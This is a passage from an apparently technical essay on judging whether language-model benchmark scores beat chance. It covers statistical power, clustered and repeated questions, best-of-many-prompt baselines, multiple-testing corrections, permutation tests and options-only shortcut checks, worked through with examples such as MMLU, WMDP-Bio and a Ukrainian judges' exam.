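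For GPT-5.4 with instructions only, the choice of α decides the answer. These are its results at depth six, with the counts worked back from the published chance-corrected scores:

| Branches | Average of guessers | GPT-5.4 | Needed at α = 0.00001 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 55 | 72 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 47 | 55 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 25 | 42 | 46 | 0.00015 |
| 5 | 20 | 38 | 39 | 0.000025 |
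| 10 | 10 | 25 | 26 | 0.000013 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that random guessing can't be rejected for the model at this depth. But the model missed the threshold by only one answer in two of the five tests. Across all five, it got 207 of 500 right, where a guesser would average 138. The probability of guessing that many correctly is less than one in a billion, so GPT-5.4 can evidently do some six-step planning without examples. At α = 0.001, its limit would have been six steps. At α = 0.05, it would have been seven, though the evidence at that depth is much weaker.

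The threshold also depends on the number of graphs per test. To save money, the researchers used 100 for the GPT models and 2,048 for the others. On ten-branch graphs, a Qwen model therefore needed about 13% accuracy to pass, while a GPT model needed 26%. A GPT model with a true accuracy of 20%, twice the guessing rate, would pass about 9% of the time. At α = 0.05, it would pass about 87% of the time.

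How strict α should be depends on which mistake is worse. If a company announces that its model has a new ability, the main worry is a false positive, and a strict α guards against it. *The Depth Ceiling* argues partly that models lack an ability, and that monitoring their written reasoning is safer as a result. The dangerous mistake for that argument is missing an ability that exists, which a strict α makes more likely. The headline figure of seven steps comes from the test with worked examples, so the missed result at depth six does not change it. But the miss does mean that seven is the greatest depth at which a strict test on 100 graphs could detect planning, and weaker planning at greater depths could have gone unnoticed.

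### How many questions a test needs

The probability that a model with a stated true accuracy reaches the critical value is the *power* of the test. Evaluators often aim for 80%. To test a model with true accuracy *p* against a guessing rate *g*, the number of questions needed is approximately

*n* = [ (*z*_α √(*g*(1 − *g*)) + *z*_β √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − *g*) ]²

where *z*_α is 1.645 for a one-sided α of 0.05 and *z*_β is 0.842 for 80% power.

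Suppose the true accuracy is 30% and the guessing rate is 25%. The top of the fraction is 1.645 × 0.433 + 0.842 × 0.458, which is 1.098. Dividing by 0.05 gives 21.96, and squaring that gives about 480 questions. Many tests are shorter. This is how often a model with a true accuracy of 30% would reach the critical value on four-option tests of different lengths:

| Questions | Critical value at α = 0.05 | Power |
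|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 | 11% |
| 100 | 33 | 29% |
| 198 | 61 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 274 | 97% |

On GPQA Diamond, such a model's score would be statistically indistinguishable from guessing more often than not. If a paper reports that a model "did not significantly exceed chance" on a test of this size, a reader needs to know what accuracy the test could have detected before concluding much from it.

The number of questions needed to distinguish a score from chance is inversely proportional to the square of the difference between them. Distinguishing 26% from 25% takes about 11,700 questions, so MMLU is just long enough to detect a difference of one percentage point.

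Comparing two models requires a different formula because both scores are uncertain. Miller gives one for models that answer the same questions. In an example with plausible values, detecting a difference of three percentage points with 80% power requires about 970 questions.

Very long tests create the opposite problem, because tiny differences become significant. A score of 25.6% on MMLU is significantly above chance at α = 0.05. That is 3,596 correct answers out of 14,042, about 85 more than guessing gives on average. A model that knew the answers to 114 questions and guessed the rest would average the same score, and one that knew nothing but always answered D would score higher. On a test this long, the size of the difference is a much better guide to a model's capability than the p-value.

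### What is random when the model is not

All these calculations treat the score as partly luck. But a program that picks the option with the highest probability will give the same answers every time, so if the questions and the answer key are fixed too, it is not obvious where the luck comes from.

The randomness can come from the placement of the correct answers. If the test writers put each correct answer at a random position, a model that chooses positions without regard to the content has a 1 in *k* chance of being right on each question, even if its choices are predictable. Placement also affects real scores. *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* (2024) found that shuffling the contents of the options on MMLU lowered accuracy for every model tested, by different amounts. The published order is one of many possible orders, and it seems to have favoured those models.

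Placing the correct answers at random does not randomize the score of a model that picks options by their content, for example by always choosing the longest. Moving the longest option from B to D does not change whether it is correct. For such a model, the luck has to come from the choice of questions. Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary collection of questions that the benchmark could have included. A deterministic model has a fixed accuracy on that larger collection, and its score on the benchmark varies with the sample. If the questions are independent draws, the binomial distribution applies again.

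Treating the 198 questions as a random sample from a larger pool is an idealisation, because benchmark authors don't choose questions at random. Readers still usually want to know about the larger pool, since few care about those 198 questions in particular.

The third source is randomness in how the model writes its answers. The *temperature* setting controls it, and at zero the model always picks the most probable token. Miller warns against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores. In one of his examples, a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across true-or-false questions. At temperature zero, each chance becomes either 0 or 1. This removes the randomness within each question but triples the variance between questions, so the score depends more on which questions are chosen.

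A *permutation test* avoids some of these assumptions. The evaluator keeps the model's answers as they are, shuffles the answer key across the questions, and counts the matches. After a few thousand shuffles, the p-value is

(1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real key) / (1 + number of shuffles)

With 99 shuffles, a model that scores higher with the real key than with any shuffled one has a p-value of 0.01.

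Shuffling the key preserves how often the model picks each letter and how often each letter is correct, which is the main advantage of a permutation test for multiple-choice benchmarks. A model that always answers D gets the same score on MMLU with every shuffle, so its p-value is 1, even though the binomial test rejects uniform guessing. A permutation test therefore distinguishes a preference for a common letter from a link between the model's answers and the questions, though that link could still be a clue in the wording. If questions have different numbers of options, the evaluator should shuffle the key only among questions with the same number.

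Combrisson and Jerbi compared the binomial formula with the permutation test on random noise, using 10,000 shuffles for each test length. The thresholds were close, with the permutation thresholds slightly higher on short tests. Combrisson and Jerbi see another advantage of permutation in brain-signal research, where each recording is used to train a classifier in some rounds and to test it in others. This makes the results depend on each other, so the binomial formula gives p-values that are too small. Retraining a classifier after every shuffle is slow, but for a language model the evaluator only has to compare the stored answers with the shuffled answer key, which takes seconds.

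### Repeated and grouped questions

The binomial distribution assumes that *n* counts independent questions. Evaluators can easily make *n* look larger than it is.

Suppose a test has 20 four-option questions, each translated into ten languages with the options in the same order. That makes 200 items, for which the binomial critical value is 61. If a model guesses at random but gives the same answer in every language, each correct guess counts as ten correct items. The model therefore reaches the critical value if it guesses 7 or more of the 20 original questions correctly, which has a probability of 21.4%, over four times the intended 5%.

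If the model made a fresh random guess for every item, the grouping would do no harm. The problem arises when the answers within a group tend to be right or wrong together, as they do for translations of one question or several questions about one passage. Statisticians summarise this with the *design effect*, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives as

design effect = 1 + ρ × (average group size − 1)

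where ρ is the correlation between answers in the same group. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent questions. With 1,000 questions in groups of five and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1.8 and the test is worth about 560 questions. In the example with ten languages the correlation is 1, so the design effect is 10 and the 200 items are worth 20.

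Miller measured the effect on real benchmarks by computing the standard error of Anthropic models' scores with and without allowing for groups. The last column here divides the number of questions by the square of that ratio:

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Standard error with groups, relative to without | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,000 |
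| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 700 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but provides less information about a model's average accuracy. The ratios would differ for other models, particularly those scoring near chance, so an evaluator has to compute them from each model's answers.

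Miller's correction needs enough groups, and *GYROval* cites a standard minimum of about 50. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the correction gave intervals that were too narrow on small tests, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage. With few groups, a simple alternative is a permutation test that gives all translations of a question the same new correct answer.

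Asking the same question many times has a similar effect. If a model answers each question *K* times and the evaluator averages the results for each question, the variance of the overall score is

(variance between questions + average variance within a question / *K*) / *n*

Repeating each question reduces only the second term. In an example where difficulty is spread evenly, Miller finds that collecting two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and collecting four cuts it by half. Repeats cannot cut the variance there by more than two thirds, so any further reduction requires new questions.

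Treating all *K* × *n* answers as separate questions is a mistake that statisticians call pseudoreplication, and it exaggerates the evidence more as *K* grows. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) compares it to counting one person who reads 40 sentences as 40 people. One data set in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) contains 670 judged responses to 52 distinct prompts, and the paper uses 52 as the sample size. Counting all 670 would have made the standard error about 3.6 times too small.

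Repeated trials can mislead even when the evaluator requires the answers to agree. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) proposes giving credit only if a model answers a question correctly ten times out of ten. For questions with five options, it gives the probability of doing this by guessing as 0.0000001. That is correct if the model guesses independently each time, but a model that picks one option at random and repeats it succeeds with probability 0.2, the same as in a single trial.

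*CamSpokenNLI* handles repeated runs well. It runs each experiment with three random seeds on the same items, and notes that the number of seeds above chance shows consistency but doesn't replace independent replication. In the condition that trained on Pidgin and tested on Camfranglais, the three runs got 43, 50 and 44 of 114 items right, and only the second was significant. Pooling them as 137 of 342 would give a p-value of about 0.005, whereas a single run with their average score, about 46, has a p-value of 0.07.

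## Correcting for many prompts, models and subjects

The Winograd Schema Challenge is a common-sense test with 273 questions, each asking which of two people or things a pronoun refers to. *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (Trichelair, Emami and colleagues, 2019) calculates that a guesser scores above 55% on it with probability 0.04. If ten guessers take the test, the probability that the best of them scores above 55% is 0.37.

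The probability that one guesser scores 55% or lower is about 0.955. All ten do so with probability 0.955^10, or about 0.63, so at least one scores higher with probability 0.37. The smallest GPT-2 model in the study got 152 questions right (55.7%) with one of two scoring methods. That result has a p-value of 0.035 on its own, but the best of ten guessers would do at least as well about 30% of the time.

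A language model's accuracy can change a lot with the wording of the prompt or the choice of worked examples in it. Researchers therefore often try many prompts and report the best score, which is more likely to be high by luck the more prompts they try.

### The average score of the best guesser

Yauney and Mimno propose comparing the best of *t* prompts with the best of *t* random guessers. Let F(*k*) be the probability that one guesser gets *k* or fewer questions right. If the guessers answer independently, the probability that all of them get *k* or fewer is

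P(best ≤ *k*) = F(*k*)^*t*

The best guesser gets exactly *k* right if everyone gets *k* or fewer and at least one person gets *k*. So the probability of a best score of *k* is the probability that all get *k* or fewer, minus the probability that all get *k* − 1 or fewer:

P(best = *k*) = F(*k*)^*t* − F(*k* − 1)^*t*

Multiplying each possible score by its probability, adding up, and dividing by the number of questions gives the average accuracy of the best guesser:

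expected maximum = (1/*n*) × Σ *k* × [F(*k*)^*t* − F(*k* − 1)^*t*]

This is the *expected-maximum baseline*. With one try it equals the guessing rate. If questions have different numbers of options, F comes from the Poisson binomial distribution and the rest of the calculation stays the same.

Yauney and Mimno give an expected maximum of 57.5% for ten tries at a test of 100 two-option questions (the formula gives 57.7%). With 1,000 questions, the expected maximum would take more than 10,000 tries to reach that level.

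### The critical value for the best of many tries

The expected maximum is an average, so the best of *t* guessers often exceeds it. In the example with 100 two-option questions, the best of ten guessers gets 58 or more right about half the time. A prompt's score above this baseline is therefore weak evidence that the model knows anything.

To limit false positives to α, the evaluator needs the critical value for a best-of-*t* score. This is the smallest *c* for which

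1 − F(*c* − 1)^*t* ≤ α

The left side is the probability that at least one of *t* guessers gets *c* or more right. For ten tries at the two-option test, the critical value at α = 0.05 is 64, compared with 59 for a single try. These are the figures for 100 four-option questions:

| Tries | Average of the best guesser | How often the best guesser exceeds that average | Critical value at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
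| 1 | 25.0% | 45% | 33 |
| 10 | 31.8% | 51% | 38 |
| 200 | 37.4% | 42% | 42 |

An evaluator who tried ten prompts and kept the single-try threshold of 33 would have a false-positive rate of 37%. With 200 prompts, a model that guessed anew on each prompt would almost certainly pass at least once.

The critical value rises slowly as the number of tries grows, because guessing rarely produces very high scores. Going from ten tries to 200 raises it by only four questions.

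### How often the stronger baseline changes the conclusion

Yauney and Mimno tested six language models with about seven billion parameters each, including Llama-2-7b and Falcon-7b. The models date from 2023 and early 2024 and are far weaker than current ones. They also *quantized* the models, storing their parameters at lower precision, to make the setting harder. They used 16 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench Lite, a varied collection of language tests, with at most 200 questions per task. For each model and task, they tried prompts with one, two or four worked examples. In most cases they compared 200 randomly chosen sets of examples and kept the best score.

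This gave 288 best scores. Of the 255 that were above the ordinary guessing rate, 56 (22%) fell below the expected maximum for the same number of random guessers. Without quantization, the share was 16%. Four tasks accounted for 44 of the 56, including one on logical fallacies and one on guessing a film from emoji. On several easier tasks, no best score fell between the two baselines.

A guesser's best score often exceeds the expected maximum, so some of the 199 results above the stronger baseline could also be luck. Critical values would have put more of them in doubt.

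The stronger baseline matters less when models do well and researchers try few prompts. Yauney and Mimno reanalysed an earlier study of 11 models on 15 harder BIG-bench tasks, with ten prompts each. Of the 152 best scores above the guessing rate, only five fell below the expected maximum. In another study, which tried 320 prompt formats for Llama-2-70b, five of 51 such scores did, even with 1,000 questions per task.

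They also checked whether the stronger baseline helps to predict results on new questions. They split each task at random into a validation set with 75% of the questions and a test set with the rest, chose the best of 200 prompts on the validation set, and predicted whether it would beat the guessing rate on the test set. One rule predicted "yes" if the validation score was above the guessing rate, and the other if it was above the expected maximum. They repeated this for 100 random splits:

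| Rule | Accuracy | AUROC | "Yes" predictions that were right | Successful prompts it identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the guessing rate | 0.82 | 0.67 | 81% | 98% |
| Above the expected maximum | 0.79 | 0.80 | 92% | 79% |

The ordinary baseline has the higher accuracy because it says "yes" almost every time, and the chosen prompt succeeded in 73% of cases. AUROC gives equal weight to successes and failures. For a yes-or-no rule, it is the average of the shares of successes and failures correctly identified, so always saying "yes" scores 0.5. The figures imply that the ordinary baseline identified only about a third of the failures, and the stronger one about four fifths.

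The stronger baseline has a better cutoff but ranks the prompts the same way, because raising F to the power *t* keeps scores in the same order. Both baselines therefore had an AUROC of 0.90 when Yauney and Mimno used the probabilities themselves as predictions. The stronger baseline's advantage also comes largely from telling easy tasks apart from hard ones. Within single tasks, its AUROC was better on five and worse on six. Success was also a noisy target, because the test sets had at most 50 questions and a guesser beats the guessing rate on such a set nearly half the time.

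A related baseline applies to *coverage*, the share of questions for which at least one of many sampled answers is correct. *Keep Guessing?* (Yona, Honovich and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's coverage with that of a guesser that ignores the prompt. This comparison is essential on four-option questions, because ten independent random guesses include the right answer 94% of the time.

### Many subjects and many models

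MMLU covers 57 subjects. If an evaluator tests each subject separately at α = 0.05, a model that guesses every answer will pass in 57 × 0.05 = 2.85 of them on average, or slightly fewer because scores are whole numbers. The probability of at least one false positive is about 95%. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) does the same calculation for 60 tests and gets an average of three false discoveries.

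The *Bonferroni correction* divides α by the number of tests *m*, so a result on any of the 57 subjects is significant only if its p-value is at most 0.05/57, or 0.00088. This limits the *family-wise error rate*, the probability of at least one false positive in the whole set. It works because the probability that at least one of several events happens can't be larger than the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the tests are independent.

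The *Šidák correction* uses the exact formula for independent tests. Each test gets the level

1 − (1 − α)^(1/*m*)

which is 0.00090 for 57 tests. This is the same calculation as the best-of-*t* critical value, solved for the p-value. Bonferroni is slightly stricter, but both give the same critical values in the table for 1, 10 and 200 tries.

If every subject had 100 four-option questions, a Bonferroni correction for 57 subjects would raise the critical value for each subject from 33 to 40 correct answers. Testing ten models on all 57 subjects takes 570 tests, which would produce up to 28.5 false positives on average without correction. Correcting for all 570 tests would raise the critical value to 43.

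These corrections can be too strict for an evaluator who wants a list of subjects to investigate further. *Holm's procedure* controls the same family-wise error rate as Bonferroni and never finds fewer significant results. As *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) explains, it compares the smallest p-value with α/*m*, the next with α/(*m* − 1), and so on. The evaluator stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

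The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* instead controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among results declared significant. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank *r* for which the *r*th p-value is at most (*r*/*m*) × *q*, where *q* is the accepted false discovery rate. All results up to that rank count as significant.

Suppose a model's best eight scores, out of 57 subjects with 100 questions each, are 42, 40, 39, 38, 37, 37, 34 and 33. At the 0.05 level, the procedures give different lists:

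| Procedure | Subjects declared above chance | Lowest score included |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 8 | 33 |
| Bonferroni | 2 | 40 |
| Holm | 2 | 40 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 6 | 37 |

The fifth subject's p-value of 0.0052 is above its Benjamini–Hochberg limit of 0.0044, but it still counts as significant because the sixth subject has the same p-value and meets its limit of 0.0053.

The guarantee holds for independent tests and for certain kinds of positive dependence, as *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) notes. It also holds only on average, so false positives can make up more than 5% of a particular list.

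The choice of procedure depends on the claim. If a developer says a model has dangerous knowledge in at least one subject, a single false positive would make the claim wrong, so Bonferroni or Holm is appropriate. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a first screening, when someone will check each flagged subject. An evaluator who planned from the start to test only the overall MMLU score needs no correction for the 57 subjects.

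### When the tries are correlated

The best-of-*t* formula assumes that each try is a fresh guess. Two prompts that differ by a comma may lead a model to give nearly identical answers, so the second adds little chance of a lucky score. If 200 prompts all produced exactly the same answers, they would amount to one try, and the right critical value on 100 four-option questions would be 33. A model with a true accuracy of 35% reaches 33 about 70% of the time, but it reaches 42, the formula's critical value for 200 tries, only about 9% of the time.

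Weak models that always choose the same letter are another example. Suppose the answer key has 22 As, 24 Bs, 26 Cs and 28 Ds, and each prompt makes the model repeat one letter for every question. The model can then score only 22, 24, 26 or 28, however many prompts the evaluator tries. By comparison, the best score among 200 independent random guessers would average 37.4.

If all pairs of tries have the same correlation ρ between their scores, the gap between the guessing rate and the expected maximum is multiplied by roughly √(1 − ρ). *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) estimated this correlation for one family of related models as 0.46 when resampling single MMLU questions and 0.92 when resampling whole subjects. For ten tries on 100 four-option questions, a correlation of 0.46 would lower the expected maximum from 31.8% to about 30%, and 0.92 would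 lower it to about 27%. So an evaluator can't safely borrow a correlation from another study.

Yauney and Mimno left dependence between tries as an open problem for their baseline. An extension of the permutation test avoids having to estimate it:

1. Store the answers that the model gave with every prompt.
2. Shuffle the answer key once, and score all the prompts against this same shuffled key.
3. Record only the highest score.
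4. Repeat a few thousand times, and see how often the highest score from a shuffled key is at least as high as the real best score.

Prompts that lead to similar answers also get similar scores on each shuffled key, so the test automatically accounts for the correlation between prompts. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) applied this method to a search over 1,089 locations inside a language model, comparing the strongest correlation found with the strongest one in shuffled data.

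Selection also inflates scores that are far above chance. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied this on leaderboards, mostly for tests that are not multiple-choice. One was SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software tasks and listed 173 models in February 2026. They repeatedly drew a random sample of tasks, ranked all the models on it, and measured how far the winner's sample score exceeded its score on the full test. Scoring every model on the same sampled tasks preserves the correlation between models. After scaling for the smaller sample, they estimated that luck had added 0.9 percentage points to the leaders' 79.2%. That is irrelevant to whether the leaders beat guessing, but it matters for claims of a new record, because the median rise in the top score during 2025 was only 0.8 points.

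### Tries that nobody reports

Readers can only correct for tries that the researchers disclose. Yauney and Mimno looked at a random sample of 20 papers from EMNLP 2023, a language-processing conference, on prompting with worked examples. Six reported using several prompts, and three of these said they reported the best prompt's score. Only one said how many times it had used the validation set.

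Companies may have stronger reasons not to report every attempt. According to *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a leaderboard that ranks models by head-to-head contests, and released the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulated this practice for Chatbot Arena, which also ranks models this way. Testing 20 variants of equal average quality raised the expected best score by about 50 points, from a base of 1,200.

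No fixed correction is possible when the number of tries is unknown. A reader can still work out how many independent tries a result could survive. If the p-value for a single try is *p*, the best score stays significant as long as

*t* ≤ ln(1 − α) / ln(1 − *p*)

On 100 four-option questions with α = 0.05, the limits are:

| Best score | p-value for one try | Most tries it can survive |
|---|---|---|
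| 33 | 0.045 | 1 |
| 36 | 0.0094 | 5 |
| 38 | 0.0027 | 18 |
| 40 | 0.00069 | 74 |
| 42 | 0.00015 | 348 |
| 45 | 0.000011 | about 4,700 |

If a paper reports 36 correct answers and mentions prompt tuning, the result is doubtful, because it would no longer be significant after correcting for six tries. A score of 45 would be hard to explain by prompt tuning alone. Abandoned model versions and alternative scoring rules also count as tries, so the researchers themselves may not know the full number.

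### When a fresh test set is enough

The simplest solution is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and test it on another. If the evaluator fixes the choice before looking at the second set, uses that set once, and reports the score whatever it is, the test counts as a single try, so the ordinary critical value applies no matter how many prompts the evaluator compared on the first set.

Testing the chosen prompt on fresh questions can greatly increase power. Suppose an evaluator tries 200 prompts and chooses one with a true accuracy of 40%. On 100 fresh four-option questions, the critical value is 33 correct, and the prompt would reach it about 94% of the time. On the original questions, the critical value is 42, and a prompt with the same true accuracy would reach it only about 38% of the time.

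The error from reusing questions can be large when the selection set is small. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studied systems that repeatedly generate new candidates and keep the ones that score best on a set of selection questions. With 16 selection questions, the improvement measured on those questions after 19 rounds was 10.8 percentage points larger than the improvement on 300 held-out questions. With 256 selection questions, the difference was 1.8 points.

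For prompt searches on MMLU-Pro, *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an average gap of 1.0 to 3.1 points between the winning prompt's score and a reference score, across two subjects and two search methods, using 11 models. Much of that gap may not be error, because the reference score is a weighted average over all the shortlisted prompts, and the best prompt may really be better than that average. The weights are nearly equal; for example, prompts with accuracies of 30% and 25% would get weights of 51% and 49%. In a closer comparison from the same data, choosing a prompt on half the questions and scoring it on the other half gives results 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than scoring the winner on the questions used to choose it. Part of that difference arises because a choice based on half the questions is less reliable.

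On a poster for their software package, Yauney and Mimno advise against using the test set if the best prompt doesn't beat the expected maximum on the validation set. This saves the test questions for a more promising prompt, but in their experiments the rule missed 21% of the prompts that went on to succeed. There is little reason to follow it when test questions are plentiful or the evaluator has no more prompts to try.

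A fresh test set removes the need to correct for earlier choices, but not for choices based on its own results. If an evaluator tests five finalists on the new questions and reports the best score, the number of tries is five, and the critical value on 100 four-option questions is 36. Testing one chosen prompt separately in 57 subjects still requires a correction for 57 tests. If a research group chose its method because other people had found that it scored well on a public benchmark, that benchmark is not a fresh test set, even if the group has never used it.

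## Checking whether shortcuts explain the score

WMDP-Bio tests biology knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. It has 1,273 four-option questions, so random guessing averages 25%, and the critical value at α = 0.05 is about 27%. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest option scores 46%, so a program that only counts characters can easily exceed the critical value without knowing any biology. A score above the critical value is evidence against blind guessing, but it doesn't show that the model has the ability the test is meant to measure.

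### Cues that give answers away

Length is one of several cues that test writers leave by accident. Correct statements are often longer than wrong ones because they need qualifications. Wrong options can also be so implausible that they are easy to rule out. Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, created an extreme case by replacing the wrong options in four benchmarks with the names of cities. This raised the accuracy of small open models on MMLU from 60.2% to 98.6%.

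The way options relate to each other can also be a cue. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) describes a science question whose options were a car engine and three things found in a kitchen. Gemini 2.5 Pro was given only the options and correctly picked the engine because it was the odd one out. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model picked a glass bottle.

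A model can also score higher by favoring letters that are correct more often. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance*, found that models' unequal preferences for the answer letters affect their MMLU results. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, found an extreme case on an exam for Ukrainian judges. Without seeing the questions, Llama 3.1 8B answered A 92% of the time and scored 29.2%. Picking letters at random in the same proportions would be expected to score 28.7%, because A was correct for 29% of the questions.

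### Running an options-only baseline

An *options-only baseline* is the score a model reaches when it sees the answer options but not the question. If that score is well above the guessing rate, something in the options helps to identify the right one. To run the baseline, an evaluator can:

1. Delete the question from each prompt, or replace its words with a mask symbol so that the layout stays the same.
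2. Tell the model that the question is missing and that it must choose an option anyway.
3. Repeat the test with the correct answer in each position.
4. Try several wordings of the instruction, and include a strong model as well as the one under test.

The second step matters because chat models may refuse to answer when there is no question. Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) excluded chat models from *Does Question Really Matter?* for this reason.

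The third step removes the effect of letter preferences. A model that ignores the options' content averages exactly 1/*k* over all positions, however strong its preference, so any average above that comes from the content.

Ovcharov did this with 400 of the judges' questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 12.2% when the correct answer came first and 65.0% when it came last, and averaged 35.7%. It was therefore strongly biased toward the last position but also got some information from the options. GPT-5.6 averaged 50.2% and had almost no position bias. Amazon's Nova Pro averaged 27.1%, which was not clearly above 25%.

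The fourth step guards against a baseline that is too low. GPT-5.6's options-only score varied from 46.3% to 52.4% with the wording of the instruction. Balepur and colleagues treat their options-only scores as lower bounds because a better prompt might raise them.

Benchmarks differ a lot in how much their options give away. Song and Park masked the questions in samples of 1,000 from four benchmarks, all in a four-option format, and tested open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters:

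| Benchmark | With the question | Question masked |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| ARC (school science) | 91.4% | 40.5% |
| MMLU | 60.2% | 32.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | 83.4% | 26.7% |

Without the question, the models kept more than two thirds of their lead over guessing on HellaSwag but almost none of it on CommonsenseQA. Stronger models can do better. In tests by Balepur and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC from the options alone.

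### Shortcut questions in WMDP-Bio

O'Brien and colleagues used an options-only baseline to study models that were supposed to lack dangerous knowledge. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and others on data with text about hazardous biology removed. Points earned through shortcuts would have made the filtered models look more knowledgeable than they were.

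The researchers gave three other models only the options from WMDP-Bio. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.67%, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. They included Llama 3.3 because it is unlikely to have memorised the test, as its training data reportedly end in December 2023 and WMDP was publicly released in March 2024.

All three models got the same 405 questions (31.81%) right. Three independent guessers would all be right on only about 20 questions. Even three models with the accuracies above would all be right on only about 180 if their successes were unrelated, so the models were evidently responding to much the same information. O'Brien and colleagues classed the 405 as shortcut questions and kept the other 868 as a "robust" subset. With the questions restored, their own models scored as follows:

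| Training data | All questions | Shortcut questions | Robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |
| Strong filter | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% |
| Weak filter | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% |

(The strong filter's scores on the two subsets imply 39.3% overall, so one of the three figures in that row must be slightly wrong.)

Removing the shortcut questions cuts the unfiltered model's lead over guessing from 28 percentage points to 18. It also reduces the apparent effect of the strong filter from 13 points to about 9.

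The robust subset still contains many questions that a model can answer from the options alone, because a question stays in it if even one of the three models got it wrong. Subtracting the 405 questions that all three models got right from Llama 3.3's total leaves 291 correct answers out of 868, so it scored 33.5% on the robust subset without seeing the questions. The filtered models scored about the same *with* the questions, so their scores, though well above 25%, are weak evidence that they retain any of the biology knowledge. Their own options-only scores on these 868 questions would be a better comparison.

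O'Brien and colleagues also ran a cloze version of the test, in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models scored about what random guessing would. This suggests that their extra points on the robust subset came from comparing the options, although the cloze format is also harder in general.

### Stronger models find more cues

Questions that one model can't answer from the options alone may still be easy for another. Ovcharov started with 11,990 four-option questions from the Ukrainian judges' exam and showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options of each question, in eight random orders. Haiku picked the right option all eight times on 1,419 questions, while guessing would do so on about 0.2 questions on average. Ovcharov then removed every question that Haiku got right at least five times out of eight, which left 8,128.

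These are some of the options-only scores on the remaining questions. The third column shows what each model's letter preferences alone would earn:

| Model | Options-only score | From letter preferences | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | +26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | +24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | +10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | +8.1 |
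| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | +0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.4% | 24.7% | −4.3 |

Filtering worked for Haiku and for most of the weaker models, but GPT-5.6 still got more than half the questions right. Haiku's score is below chance because the filter kept the questions on which its top choice was wrong. To find out whether shortcuts explain a model's score, an evaluator therefore has to run the baseline on that model, because a low baseline from an older or smaller model is weak evidence that they don't.

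### Comparing the full score with the baseline

To find out whether a model uses the question, the evaluator should compare its full score with its options-only score on the same items, instead of with 1/*k*. *McNemar's test* does this by looking only at items where the two runs differ. Let *b* be the number that the model gets right only with the full input, and *c* the number it gets right only with the partial input. If the missing part makes no difference, each of these items is equally likely to fall on either side. The two-sided p-value is then

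p = 2 × P(X ≥ the larger of *b* and *c*)

where X has a binomial distribution with *b* + *c* trials and probability 1/2. (If the formula gives more than 1, the p-value is 1.)

Suppose a model gets 60 out of 100 questions right normally and 45 from the options alone. If *b* is 25 and *c* is 10, the p-value is 0.017. If *b* is 40 and *c* is 25, the scores are still 60 and 45, but the p-value is about 0.08. Readers can't run this test from the two percentages alone, so a paper should also report *b* and *c*.

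*CamSpokenNLI*, the test in Cameroon Pidgin English and Camfranglais, shows why the comparison matters. For each item, the model decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it, or does neither. The premises exist as recordings, but the models in this experiment read them as text. The equivalent of an options-only baseline is a model trained and tested on the hypotheses alone.

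The critical value for the 114 items is 47. These are the results of three training runs on Camfranglais:

| Run | Full input | Hypothesis only | Right only with full input | Right only with hypothesis | McNemar p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 60 | 20 | 28 | 0.312 |
| 2 | 51 | 49 | 21 | 19 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 55 | 52 | 18 | 15 | 0.728 |

Every score in the table is significantly above the chance level of 1/3. But a model that never saw the premises did about as well as the model given the full input, and in the first run it got eight more items right. The three full-input scores therefore don't show that the model can draw inferences.

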